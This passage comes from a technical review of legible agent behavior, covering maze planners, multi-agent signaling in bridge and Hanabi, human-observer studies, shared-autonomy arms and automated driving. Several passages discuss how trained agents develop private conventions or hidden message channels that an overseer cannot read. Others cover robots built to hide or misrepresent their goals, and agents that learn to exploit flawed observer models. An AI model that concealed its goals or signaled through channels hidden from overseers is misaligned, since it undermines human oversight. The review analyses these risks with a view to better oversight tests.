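Faria and colleagues compared PoLMDP, which scores each step without regard to the past, with the legible MDP of Miura and Zilberstein, which tracks the observer's belief. One series of tests used a 25×25 maze with three to ten goals. Another used mazes of 40 to 5,625 squares (75×75), with six goals in all but the smallest. For each maze they drew 250 pairs of a starting square and a goal, and gave each method two hours per pair. PoLMDP never ran out of time, while the legible MDP failed on roughly 40–60% of the pairs in most configurations and on 4–13% in mazes of 100 squares or fewer.

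To check whether the faster plans were harder to read, Faria and colleagues scored the plans twice, once with each method's own measure of legibility. Each method did better on its own measure, but not significantly. They used only 100 pairs per configuration because the legible MDP had solved so few, and they balanced the samples by discarding the slowest cases. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about hard problems, where tracking the observer's memory might have helped most.

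Another experiment used the legible policy to teach an inverse-reinforcement-learning program, which infers the reward function that best explains examples of behavior. The program observed an agent in four 10×10 mazes, each with six possible goals. When the examples came from random, unconnected squares, the program identified the goal about 80% of the time after five examples from the legible policy. It needed seven examples from an ordinary optimal policy to do as well, and after twelve examples, accuracy was about the same with either policy.

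When the examples were successive steps of a single walk, the difference between the policies was not significant, although the legible one seemed slightly ahead early on. This test is more relevant because an observer normally watches an agent go somewhere. The result is probably weaker because a legible policy can pick the most telling move at each random square, whereas successive steps of a walk often repeat the same evidence. Even an agent not designed to be legible also makes its goal clearer as it walks.

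### When a team gains from a legible leader

An agent can save its team time by taking a longer but more legible route. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a leader and a follower must meet at an exit that only the leader knows. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower cannot tell exit B from exit C for the first five steps, and the two need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer route that rules out C early, the follower can take a shortcut and the total drops to 16.

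*Teammates, Am I Clear?* tests this trade-off in a foraging game. Two agents collect six food items in a fixed order that only the leader knows, and both must be present to pick up an item. The follower infers the next item by Bayes' rule. In one condition the leader followed an optimal policy for the task, and in the other it followed a PoLMDP policy trained to work with an optimal follower. Each condition ran about 250 times on each of seven grids, from 5×5 to 20×20.

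Teams with the legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two, the difference was about one step (38 against 39 on the 5×5 grid and 54 against 55 on the 8×8). The follower also identified the next item sooner with the legible leader, by half a step to a full step on grids up to 8×8 and by about 8 to 17 steps on the three largest. The paper reports this improvement as significant on every grid, but the p-value for the 5×5 grid is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

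The pattern changed when the targets could run away. In a pursuit game, two hunters chased seven prey that always moved to keep their distance. On a 10×10 grid, teams with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams with an optimal leader. On a 15×15 grid, the follower still identified the next prey sooner with a legible leader, but both teams took about 135 steps. On a 20×20 grid, a legible leader improved neither identification nor capture time. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* suggests that an optimal leader's direct chase gives the prey less opportunity to cluster, and that this offsets the benefit of a legible leader's clearer signal. In the foraging game the food doesn't move, so a detour to signal intent only adds steps.

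The authors propose a leader that signals while the prey are spread out and switches to direct pursuit once they begin to gather, but they did not test one.

### How much legibility to reward

*Active Legibility* uses a method called MAAL, which adds a bonus to the task reward whenever the follower's belief moves closer to the leader's true goal. The bonus is β times the fall in the KL divergence between the belief and the true goal. The printed formula puts the two distributions in an order that makes the divergence infinite whenever the follower is unsure, so the program presumably uses the reverse order. The bonus is then β times the change in the logarithm of the probability the follower assigns to the true goal, so a misleading step reduces the leader's reward.

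The main test was a 10×16 maze with four exits. Without the bonus, the follower guessed the exit correctly in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the journey to do so. As β rose, its accuracy approached 100% and the time it needed fell by almost half. At β = 0.01, Q-learning with MAAL scored 0.89 on the task, compared with 0.54 for the best standard multi-agent algorithm tested. At β = 0.1, its score fell sharply, even though the follower was guessing the exit better.

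The scores don't seem to fit the stated penalty for moving. The agents receive +1 for finishing and, according to the paper, lose 0.1 for every square they move, which would leave room for only about one move in an episode that scores 0.89. If the true penalty was 0.01, the score would correspond to 11 moves, and the effect of β would make sense. The leader's reward for taking a follower from an even guess among four exits to certainty is β times ln 4, or about 1.39β. With that smaller penalty, the reward would offset one extra move at β = 0.01 and nearly 14 at β = 0.1.

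It is also hard to tell how much of the lead over other algorithms came from legibility, because MAAL's follower has an explicit model for inferring the leader's goal and the standard algorithms do not. A cleaner test keeps the model and sets β to zero. With SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, the bonus raised the success rate from 15% to 20%, and with a deep Q-network it raised the rate by 10%. Both versions still scored below zero on the task.

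The method did better in a second environment with continuous movement, where one agent leads two others to one of six landmarks. The second agent can see only the first, and the third only the second, so the second agent's misunderstandings pass to the third. The best version of MAAL scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best standard algorithm. The same team designed both environments to make goal recognition important, and acknowledges not knowing how the method would perform elsewhere.

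*Active Legibility* also argues that the bonus cannot make it worthwhile for a leader to walk in circles, provided that the follower holds the same belief every time the leader returns to the same square. An observer with memory will often violate that condition. The argument also wrongly treats the discount factor as harmless. Suppose the first step of a two-step loop reveals one bit and the second takes it back. With γ = 0.9, the leader gains 1 − 0.9, or 0.1 bits, for ending where it started. At β = 0.01 this is far too small to make up for the extra steps, but raising β to get clearer behavior makes such loops more attractive.

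### Talking through ordinary moves

A leader that heads for an exit shows that the exit is its goal. Actions can also carry information that has little to do with their direct effect, and players of the card game bridge rely on this. Before play starts, partners who cannot see each other's cards take turns bidding for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of tricks, usually with a named suit as trumps. The partner also learns something about the bidder's hand from each bid.

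In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained two programs to bid together while their opponents always passed. Each program has a belief network, which estimates the partner's 13 cards from the bids so far, and a policy network, which chooses the next bid. In each of eight training cycles, the belief network learns from games played with the current policy, then the policy network learns while the belief network stays fixed.

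The agent earns the game score plus a bonus for improving its partner's belief. Tian and colleagues measure the improvement against the best belief the partner has held so far, whereas MAAL measures it against the belief one step earlier. Suppose a partner's belief in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.5. Under MAAL, the agent loses 2.32 bits and then earns them back. Under Tian and colleagues' rule, it loses 2.32 bits and earns nothing for the recovery, so it cannot gain by clearing up confusion it caused.

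In tests on 30,000 deals, averaged over six training runs, programs without the belief bonus learned faster at first than programs trained with the full method, but more slowly later. Tian and colleagues attribute the full method's slower start to the time its programs spend learning a way to communicate.

They then worked out what the bids meant, using the point count bridge players use to value a hand (four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen, one for a jack). A program that opened with one spade held on average 4.5 points in spades and about two in each other suit. After the bid, its partner estimated 4.6 points in spades. Most opening bids in a suit worked this way, and a stranger could guess their meaning. But programs that opened with four clubs held 6.6 points in clubs and 5.3 in diamonds, and the partner raised its estimate for both suits. The bid's name doesn't suggest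 diamonds, but the partner could infer them because it had learned from games in which the same policy did the bidding.

A second task from the same paper produced a signal that anyone could read. Only the Guide is told which of three landmarks is the goal, and it can communicate with the Listener only by moving. With the belief bonus, the Guide learned to go to the goal and the Listener learned to follow it. Without the bonus, the Listener learned to ignore the Guide and moved to the middle of the three landmarks. The belief networks in this task had learned from a naive agent that was not trying to communicate, and they did not adapt to the Guide's signals, which probably helped to keep the signals natural. The bridge programs lacked this constraint because each new belief network learned from whatever the policy was doing at the time.

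### Signals that only partners can read

The problem is more severe in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one in each color, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend a token to point out all of a teammate's cards of one color or one rank. Tokens are scarce, so good players also consider why a teammate chose a particular hint. If someone points out your only red card for no obvious reason, you can infer that you should play it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that even beginners make such inferences in their first game.

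Bard and colleagues trained many copies of one learning program from different random starting points, each playing only with itself. In two-player games, the ten best copies all scored at least 20 with themselves. When they were paired with one another, the scores dropped sharply, and some copies scored close to zero with every other partner. One copy used color hints to mean that the teammate could probably discard its fourth card. Another used different colors to indicate which card to play. The second copy would take the first's suggestion to discard as an instruction to play, and three such mistakes end the game with no points.

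The learned programs did no better with SmartBot, a player that follows hand-written rules. SmartBot crashed because its partner made moves that its rules didn't account for, and after simple repairs the pair scored zero. None of the programs in these tests could adapt to a new partner, so the results show how much their conventions differed, not how quickly a better observer might have learned them. Different training runs don't always produce different conventions. A second learning method, which remembered only the last action, arrived at nearly the same strategy every time.

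In all these cases the private meanings arose by accident, but Wang, Chen and colleagues build them in deliberately in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024). They reserve certain actions, such as hints in Hanabi, to carry messages, and give all the agents the same table for translating between messages and actions. In one version the table is random from the beginning. In another, the agents first learn what to tell each other over an open channel, and the designers then assign those messages to actions.

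Their strongest version for Hanabi uses a trick from puzzles in which people must guess the color of their own hats, so that one hint gives every teammate a separate message. Suppose there are four players and eight possible messages, numbered 0 to 7. The player giving the hint works out a message for each teammate from that teammate's cards, say 3, 6 and 5. These add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the player gives the hint that stands for 6. The first teammate can see the other two hands and work out their messages, 6 and 5. Subtracting their total, 11, from 6 gives −5, and adding 8 gives 3, the first teammate's own message. The other two find their messages in the same way.

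In four-player Hanabi, this method scored 24.91 out of 25 in the best training run, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning algorithm. A search program that also used a hat strategy had already reached 24.96. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the table that links messages to hints in six ways and let the agents adjust how they acted on the messages. Some of the shuffled tables gave better results than the original, so a hint about red cards does not have to mean anything about red cards for the team to score well.

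Such behavior is about as informative to an agent's partners as the game allows, but a person watching without the table sees a player point out some cards for no apparent reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver who cannot understand the sender's intention learns nothing from the choice of a hint. An overseer watching a team of trained agents is in much the same position as a Hanabi player from another training run.

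### Observers that share the agent's assumptions

A simulated observer can make an agent look more readable than it is, even without a private code. Often the observer is part of the training. According to *Active Legibility*, Bied and Chetouani (2020) placed an observer model inside the learning process and used it to shape the agent's reward. Zhao and colleagues (2020) scored a robot's movements with a recurrent neural network that predicts motion. In MAAL, the leader has access to the follower's actual belief during training. The two bridge programs of Tian and colleagues share one belief network, so each learned to inform a copy of itself.

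If the same model supplies both the training reward and the test score, a higher score shows only that the training worked. The agent has learned to move in ways that are informative to that model, and the score would rise just as much if the model resembled real observers poorly. Errors in the model can make this worse, because the agent will learn to exploit them. The comparison by Faria and colleagues avoids part of this problem by scoring every plan with a rival's measure as well as their own. But both measures convert the same optimal Q-values into probabilities with the same kind of exponential formula, so they are less independent than they look.

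Their inverse-reinforcement-learning pupil is a somewhat harder test, because it was not trained on legible policies and its model of the agent assumed ordinary, roughly optimal behavior. It was still given the maze layout, and the true goal was always one of the six it could choose from. None of these simulations tests how an observer would interpret an agent whose goal was not on the list.

Bard and colleagues propose a stricter procedure for Hanabi that designers could adapt. The program under test watches ten games by a team it has never met, takes one player's place for a single game, and then forgets everything before the next trial. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each unfamiliar team. To test legibility, a designer would reverse the roles, collecting observers that had trained with other agents or that made different assumptions about how rational an agent is, and measuring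 how early each one identified the new agent's goal. Tian and colleagues left to future work the question of how their programs would cope with a partner whose beliefs worked differently.

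## Experiments with human observers

Faria and colleagues also tested PoLMDP, their method for training a legible policy, on people. They recruited 150 participants online and disguised the study as a guessing game. Each person watched ten short videos of a robot in a maze with six colored areas, one of which was its destination. For one group, the robot followed the PoLMDP policy, and for the other, it followed an ordinary optimal policy. Participants stopped each video when they thought they knew the destination, chose a color and rated their confidence. At the end they received a score based on how fast they had guessed correctly.

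| Measure | PoLMDP policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | about 85% | about 70% |
| Mean time | 15.67 s | 18.22 s |
| Mean confidence (out of 7) | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Random guessing would have been right 17% of the time, so people also read the ordinary policy fairly well.

The times are harder to interpret than the percentages, because Faria and colleagues scored every wrong guess at the full length of the video. A group that guesses wrong more often will therefore look slower even if its members stop the videos just as early. If each video lasted 30 seconds and people who guessed correctly stopped it after 13 seconds in both groups, the averages would be about 15.6 and 18.1 seconds, almost exactly the reported ones. The whole difference in time could come from the difference in accuracy, and the published averages cannot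 show whether people also recognized the goal sooner.

The significance tests treated the 1,500 answers as independent, although each person gave ten of them. This probably doesn't matter much. If each person's ten answers had been perfectly correlated, the test statistic for accuracy would drop from 48.9 to about 4.9, still above the usual threshold of 3.84. A bigger concern is that there were only 37 videos for each policy, so about 20 people judged each one. If everyone who saw a given video had given the same answer, the statistic would be about 2.4, below the threshold. People surely disagreed more than that, and the 15-point gap is probably real, but the 1,500 answers cover only a small number of routes.

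The confidence ratings may be the most interesting result for an overseer. People who watched the optimal policy were wrong twice as often as the other group but only 0.3 points less confident, so observers' confidence was a poor indicator of how hard the behavior was to read.

Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein (2021), in *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, ran a user study of the approach in which the agent tracks the observer's belief, which PoLMDP was meant to improve on by using less computation. They also found that people interpreted legible behavior better than standard optimal behavior, but described their evidence as initial. Neither study compared the two legible methods with each other, so it remains unclear whether people benefit from an agent that remembers what they have already seen.

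### Learning from people's reactions

A designer who doesn't know how people infer goals can use their reactions to train the robot, without writing a legibility formula or a model of the observer. Busch, Grizou and colleagues did this with 30 people and a humanoid robot in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (2017). The robot reached for one of several colored buttons, and the person had to press a button of the same color as soon as they were confident which one it would be. The robot's reward depended on how quickly and successfully the pair finished. Grizou explains in *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* that this indirectly rewards legibility, because a person who recognizes the robot's target sooner can press the matching button sooner.

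*Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (Hoang Dinh, Oguz and colleagues, 2019) describes the learning method, which Stulp, Grizou and colleagues (2015) used in an earlier version of the work. The robot's hand moves as if a spring were pulling it to the target, and an additional force bends its path. The robot tries several variations of that force with a person, scores each by how long the person took to guess the target and whether the guess was correct, and shifts toward the variations that scored best. The force fades to zero during the movement, so learning changes only the hand's path and the hand always arrives at its target.

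Busch and colleagues found that behavior optimized for one person was also more legible to others, even though a reward like this could have produced a private code. After enough trials with one partner, a small wiggle could have come to mean "red", much as hints in Hanabi came to mean "discard" for programs that trained together. According to Hoang Dinh and colleagues, new partners predicted the robot's target better from the start, which can shorten the time the robot needs to adapt to them. How well a movement worked for people in general also depended on how the designers represented the policy.

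Accounts differ on whether the robot could generalize its legible behavior to new tasks. Faria and colleagues write that it could, but Hoang Dinh and colleagues say that Busch's team tested only new people. The second account fits the abstract of Busch's paper, which reports transfer between people and describes only the cost function as independent of the task. A designer could use the same reward for a new task but would have to train the robot again. Hoang Dinh and colleagues tried to shorten this retraining by deriving policies for new tasks from ones the robot had already learned, and report that it then adapted faster.

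Training with people is slow because every trial takes up someone's time. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *An Actor-Critic Approach for Legible Robot Motion Planner*, instead used their motion-predicting network in place of a human observer during training, then tested the result with people.

### Where the observer stands

The maze videos showed every participant the same view, but people who share a room with a robot see its movements from different angles. *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023), a doctoral thesis, reports an experiment in which a robot poured water into cups held by three people. The 33 participants, in groups of three, didn't know whom the robot would serve next. Each group saw three kinds of movement: a predictable (direct) reach, a legible (exaggerated) one, and a hybrid that used hand-written rules to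 choose between them.

Legible movements produced neither significantly faster reactions nor significantly fewer wrong predictions than predictable ones. With only 11 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the PoLMDP article, which Faria co-wrote, describes the water-serving study as showing that efficient movements led to worse collaboration. The hybrid produced significantly faster reactions than either the legible or the predictable movements. It used the direct reach when other cups closely surrounded the target, and the exaggerated reach when the other cups were all on one side and the arm could approach from the other side.

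The legible movement tended to help the person the robot was approaching recognize that it was coming to them, but it hardly helped the other two people in the group recognize that it was going to someone else. Some participants complained that, from where they stood, the robot had seemed to be coming toward them, and they had moved toward it.

Faria's solution was to score a movement separately for each person and average the results:

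Legibility for the group = (1/N) · Σ Legibility as seen by person n

To calculate each person's score, the planner first projects the robot's path onto the flat image that person would see. The projection accounts for viewing angle, since a swing that looks wide from the side may be almost invisible to someone sitting straight ahead.

In simulation, Faria compared these movements with movements optimized for only one of the three viewpoints. The averaging method had the better group score in 25 of 36 comparisons. Faria suggests that it scored worse in the other 11 because one person sometimes had an especially good view, which equal weighting diluted. But the group score also weights everyone equally, so a planner that maximized it could never score worse. The optimizer probably got stuck in local optima.

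Faria then showed videos of a simulated robot to 315 people online. The robot reached for a soda can, a rubber duck or a telephone, and participants guessed which after 6, 12 and 18 seconds of movement. When the planner had averaged over viewpoints, 79.6% of correct answers came after the 6-second clip, compared with 68.5% when it had optimized for one viewpoint. The mean times, again with wrong guesses counted at full length, were 10.2 and 11.3 seconds. These figures imply that between a fifth and a quarter of the answers were wrong in both groups, so the improvement here seems to have been in speed rather than accuracy.

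A movement can have a high average score even if one viewer barely understands it. If it scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three viewers, its average is 0.7, so a planner that maximizes the average would choose it over a movement that scores 0.65 for everyone. A planner that maximizes the lowest score would choose the second movement. Some designers deliberately favor one viewer. The experiments in *Legibot* (2024), for example, place a "target observer" and an "unintended observer" in the same scene. An overseer who isn't the intended audience could understand as little as the viewer who scores 0.3.

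The designer can also give the viewpoint to the policy as an input, so that the robot moves differently for different viewers. Chiu, Nguyen and colleagues trained such policies in *Viewpoint-Conditioned Legible Motion Planning with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* and asked their friends to watch six ten-second videos. The reinforcement-learning policy scored 0.75, the expert demonstrations 0.65, and a policy that imitated them 0.64. The test was too small and informal to rank the methods.

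### Showing what the robot believes

In the experiments so far, the person had to infer the robot's goal, but in shared autonomy the robot infers the person's. For example, someone with a motor impairment might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot is helping them reach and has to keep steering in case it is the wrong one.

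Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the robot's help reveal its inference. The robot chooses the movement with the highest value of λ · L + Q, where Q is higher the closer the movement brings the arm to the inferred goal, and L is a measure of legibility:

L = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most likely alternative)

The probabilities come from a model of how a user with each goal would steer. If a movement is four times as probable for a user who wants the tissue as for one who wants the cup, L is log 4, or about 1.39. The robot takes more control as its confidence rises and as it gets closer to the object, and it takes over entirely when the user lets go of the joystick.

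Twenty people tried this in a simulation with two targets only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. Participants identified the inferred target in 54% of trials with λ at 0, which is close to chance, 96% with λ at 5, and 99% with λ at 10. They felt that the robot had understood them in 38%, 96%, and 99% of trials, respectively.

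These are the largest effects in any of the human studies, but the targets were placed to make ordinary help as ambiguous as possible. The participants also knew their own goals. If the robot usually had the right target at the pause, a participant who sensed that it was right could answer the second question by naming their own goal. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the robot was right at that point, so it is hard to say how much people learned from the movement itself.

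Making the robot more legible had mixed results. People rated it as more intuitive at λ = 10 than at λ = 5, but they rated the collaboration about the same in both cases, and some found the more legible robot too assertive.

In a second experiment, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help reduced their joystick input by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. For safety, Liu and colleagues didn't pause the arm to ask participants what they thought it had inferred. The reduced input therefore suggests that people trusted the robot to continue, but it doesn't show that they had read its belief correctly.

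Neither experiment tested legible help when the robot is confidently wrong. Legible help should be most useful then, because the user could notice the mistake early. But the robot also takes more control when it is confident, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the robot's wrong belief harder for the user to ignore.

### Goals that are not on the list

All these studies gave people a short list of possible goals, and the true goal was always on it. The list had six areas in the maze, three objects on the table and two targets in the shared-autonomy experiments. Participants could not answer "none of these", so the researchers could not measure how often people would overlook an unlisted goal or suspect one that did not exist.

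People seem to consider other explanations when behavior looks strange. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes an experiment with a robot that could be fetching either coffee or mail. Once it moves far enough to the right, it can no longer reach the mail, so the usual formulas imply that it is going for coffee. When the robot followed a route that people would expect, 28 of 31 participants correctly guessed coffee. The paper argues that an observer who is unsure how the robot works may not draw this conclusion from an unexpected route, even if that route rules out the mail just as firmly. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) found that exaggerating a robot's reach made it less expressive.

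A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 45% to A, 45% to B and 10% to "something else". Any path has a likelihood of 0.05 under "something else". The robot is going to B, and the observer judges detours by Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. In the first case, the path is a detour of 2 units for B and 5 for A. In the second, the robot exaggerates more, and the detours are 4 units for B and 9 for A.

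| Observer's belief in B | Moderate exaggeration | Strong exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Only A and B possible | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| "Something else" also possible | 0.88 | 0.62 |

An experiment that offers only A and B would record the first row, in which the stronger exaggeration looks like an improvement.

The designers also wanted people to understand these agents, so the results don't show how well people would infer the goal of an agent built to conceal it. The robots in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), for example, take paths that delay a correct guess or suggest a false goal.

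Wrong guesses also had little consequence for participants in the video studies. In the maze study, a wrong guess only lowered a score shown at the end, so it was reasonable to guess early. By contrast, an overseer who stops a harmless agent wastes its work, and one who lets a harmful agent continue may not get another chance to stop it. Overseers also have to stay alert for long periods in which nothing goes wrong, whereas these participants watched short clips and knew that each one had a goal to guess. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines a more realistic role, in which a person supervises a working robot and intervenes to prevent a mistake or to teach it.

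A test for oversight would have to include some agents whose goals are not on the list, let participants report that a goal is not listed, and penalize both missed cases and false alarms. It should also compare legible agents with ordinary ones, because legibility training could make the misses more frequent. In the maze study, people who watched the PoLMDP policy reported a median confidence of 7 out of 7. An observer that sure the robot is going to the blue area has little reason to consider what else it might do there.

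## Evidence from driving: recorded traffic, simulators and virtual reality

Driving is the main practical use for intent-expressive behavior because road users constantly act on guesses about what others will do, with a few seconds to decide and usually no way to ask. A driver makes room for a car that seems about to change lanes, and a pedestrian steps off the curb expecting the approaching car to stop.

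Turn signals are only a partial guide to a driver's intent. *Coming In!* (Lee, Britten and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which German drivers used them in 79% of lane changes and US drivers in 44%. Speed and lateral position convey much of the remaining information about intent. Cars could also announce their plans by radio, but pedestrians have no receivers, and a survey, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), lists packet loss, stale messages and malicious packets among the reasons to study other channels.

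It is hard to say how often unclear driving causes trouble. *Interact, Instruct to Improve* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 31% of disengagements in California, in which an automated vehicle stops driving itself, to misread intent. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes what appears to be the same 31% to unwanted maneuvers or failures to anticipate other road users. This broader description includes cases in which the vehicle misread people, which clearer driving would not directly fix.

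### A readability term in a highway planner

Suppose an automated car is following a slower one in the right lane while a faster car approaches from behind in the left lane. The automated car could pull out now or let the faster car pass first. If the faster car's driver can't tell which it will do, both may hold back. Brüdigam, Ahmic and colleagues (2018), in *Legible Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving on Highways*, tried to resolve this standoff with model predictive control. At each step, the planner predicts the car's motion over the next four seconds, finds the cheapest sequence of steering and acceleration commands, carries out the first one and plans again. Their cost has two parts:

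J = J_general + w · Σ 1 / (c + P(M | state))

J_general covers comfort, following distance and alignment with the road. M is the maneuver the car has already chosen, P is the probability the other driver assigns to it, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum runs over the planned steps.

This cost limits exaggeration. Raising P from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the cost of a step by about 4.9 before weighting, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.14. Correcting a wrong impression therefore reduces the planner's cost much more than making a fairly clear plan even clearer.

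Brüdigam and colleagues wrote the observer model by hand, in which overtaking is more likely the closer the car is to the one ahead and the further left it is in its lane. The simulated driver behind passes if the probability that the car will stay in its lane exceeds 0.85, makes room if the probability of overtaking exceeds 0.85, and otherwise hangs back. Without the readability term, the planner aims to follow at 45 meters. At that distance, with the car centered in its lane, the formula gives overtaking a probability of 0.33, so the driver behind hangs back.

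With the term, a car that planned to wait dropped back and moved right, and the faster car passed. A car that planned to overtake moved left, and the faster car made room. By the same formula, distance alone can signal waiting but not overtaking. A centered car shows that it will wait by dropping back to about 50 meters, and moving to the far right edge of the lane reduces the required distance by only about a meter. Even at the minimum distance of 40 meters, the probability of overtaking is only 0.84 for a centered car, so the car also has to move left to cross the threshold.

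The simulated driver computed its beliefs with the same formula that the planner optimized, so this result is weak evidence about real drivers. Brüdigam and colleagues left user studies to future work. They kept the planner's safety limits as hard constraints, so the readability term can change only which permitted plan the car follows.

### Copying how people signal

Designers can avoid writing an observer model if they copy the signals that drivers already use. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) did this for left turns across oncoming traffic in *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*. They took 268 encounters between a left-turning car and an oncoming one from SIND, a set of drone recordings of an intersection in Tianjin, China. Drivers who went first started steering and drifting left before the stop line and then turned directly,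 while those who yielded drove straight some way into the intersection before turning.

Another program decides whether the car goes first or yields, and their planner generates candidate trajectories that fit that decision. Before the stop line, the candidates can include an early drift if the car is going first. Inside the intersection, each candidate must end within two standard deviations of the average lateral position of human drivers who made the same decision.

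The planner then scores the candidates with a reward that Liu and colleagues learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted sum of features for speed, smoothness and the time separating the two cars at the point where their paths cross. The method assumes that drivers choose better trajectories more often, without always choosing the best:

P(trajectory) = exp(θ · f) / Σ exp(θ · f′)

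Here f is the trajectory's list of features, θ is the list of weights, and the sum runs over all the candidates, each with its own features f′. This is a Boltzmann distribution, the exponential form that many observer models use. Training compares the average features of human trajectories with those the formula predicts. If people drive more smoothly than predicted, the weight on smoothness rises. The paper presents the distribution as a way to imitate the variation in human choices, but in the algorithm it describes, the planner takes the highest-scoring candidate.

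The car's expressiveness comes entirely from the limits on its candidates, since none of the features in this reward measures legibility. The method therefore needs no theory of how observers think. However, it can only reproduce conventions found in the recordings, and drivers elsewhere may signal differently.

The limits made the planner faster and more accurate. It considered about half as many candidates as the same learning method without the limits, and its error in predicting a yielding driver's final position fell from 0.57 to 0.26 meters. For drivers who went first, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.39 meters. The planner still signaled less than people, with an average lateral offset of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the human trajectories.

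Liu and colleagues also had 14 people drive toward the automated car in a simulator, for 280 encounters in total. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how clearly the car expressed its intent was 5, compared with 3 for the version without the limits. Participants reported that they understood the car earlier.

The benefit was small when it was unclear who should go first, which is when drivers would need it most. The left-turning car's mean clarity rating was then 3.64, and the improvement just missed significance (p = 0.057). The improvement was about as small when the participant, who was driving straight on, clearly had priority (p = 0.058). When the turning car clearly had priority, its mean rating was 4.64 and the improvement was highly significant, but a person who already expects the car to go will find an early drift easy to interpret. The ratings also measure only how well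 people felt they understood the car, not whether they understood it correctly.

### Telling and asking

A driver who edges toward the next lane shows an intention and also learns whether the driver behind will make room or close the gap. Li and colleagues model both effects. In their model, the driver changing lanes (the ego driver) plans knowing that the other driver is inferring how badly the ego driver wants to change lanes. The ego driver is also unsure how much the other driver cares about the gap in front.

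Pride measures how much the ego driver's movement changes the other driver's belief:

Pride = k · (1 − exp(−KL[belief after ‖ belief before]))

The factor k is larger when a lane change would be safer. Prejudice is how far the ego driver's initial belief about the other driver is from the truth. Since the truth is unknown, Li and colleagues approximate prejudice by how much the other driver's response changes that belief. Inquiry is how much the ego driver, before seeing the response, expects it to change that belief. This equals the mutual information between the response and the other driver's preference.

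For example, suppose the other driver is equally likely to be accommodating or stubborn. If the ego driver makes a small move toward the lane, and an accommodating driver would brake 90% of the time and a stubborn one 10%, the response gives an average of 0.53 bits of information about the driver's type. If the ego driver only speeds up, and an accommodating driver would brake 60% of the time and a stubborn one 40%, the response gives an average of 0.03 bits.

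The pride term can reward a confident wrong belief as much as a confident right one, as can a bonus for reducing an observer's uncertainty.

Li and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight individual human drivers gave to pride, inquiry, their own interests and the other driver's interests. They did not use this reward to train a car. The data came from NGSIM, a widely used set of recordings of US highway traffic. In one case, a driver about to change lanes slowed by about 2 m/s. A model without communication terms predicted that the driver would speed up and stay in the lane. The model with those terms predicted the slowdown, because slowing scored 1.78 on inquiry, compared with 0.91 for speeding up.

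For 24 lane changes that the driver had to make, the communication terms reduced the error in predicted position after three seconds from 1.75 to 1.40 meters on training scenes (20%) and from 1.72 to 1.46 meters on test scenes (15%). For 16 optional lane changes, the error on test scenes fell by only 7%, and the model did slightly better there without pride. The test was also easy, because the test scenes never involved a new driver and probably shared much of their data with the training scenes. Li and colleagues cut each encounter, which typically lasted about 15 seconds, into 50 three-second scenes, which must therefore overlap, and used 35 for training and 15 for testing.

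Surprisingly, the estimated weight on pride averaged −0.14 for required lane changes and −0.18 for optional ones, and only two of the optional lane changes had a positive weight. In a mutual-information reward, a negative weight trains an agent to hide its goal. These drivers probably weren't hiding anything, since small, late movements made for comfort also reveal little. But a planner trained to imitate them would learn to be just as hard to read. Drivers at the Tianjin intersection did signal, so whether imitation produces legible driving seems to depend on the maneuver.

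To check whether the calculated quantities match what drivers experience, Li and colleagues had ten people drive in pairs in two linked simulators. At low levels of pride, ratings of how clearly drivers had expressed their intent rose with pride (R² = 0.71, p = 0.07). At high levels, the relation disappeared. Across all levels of pride, higher ratings of road rage were associated with lower clarity ratings (p = 0.003). Prejudice correlated weakly with how well drivers felt they understood each other (R² = 0.12, p = 0.08). The paper calls the correlations for pride and prejudice significant, although neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. A separate analysis did find a significant effect of pride on clarity when pride was low.

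### Braking as a message to pedestrians

A car that brakes just enough to stop in front of a pedestrian is driving safely, but the pedestrian may not realize in time that it is stopping. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, calculated when a car should brake harder than it needs to. Their model of the pedestrian uses the time gap τ, which is the car's distance d divided by its speed v, and the rate at which that gap changes:

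rate of change of τ = −a · d / v² − 1

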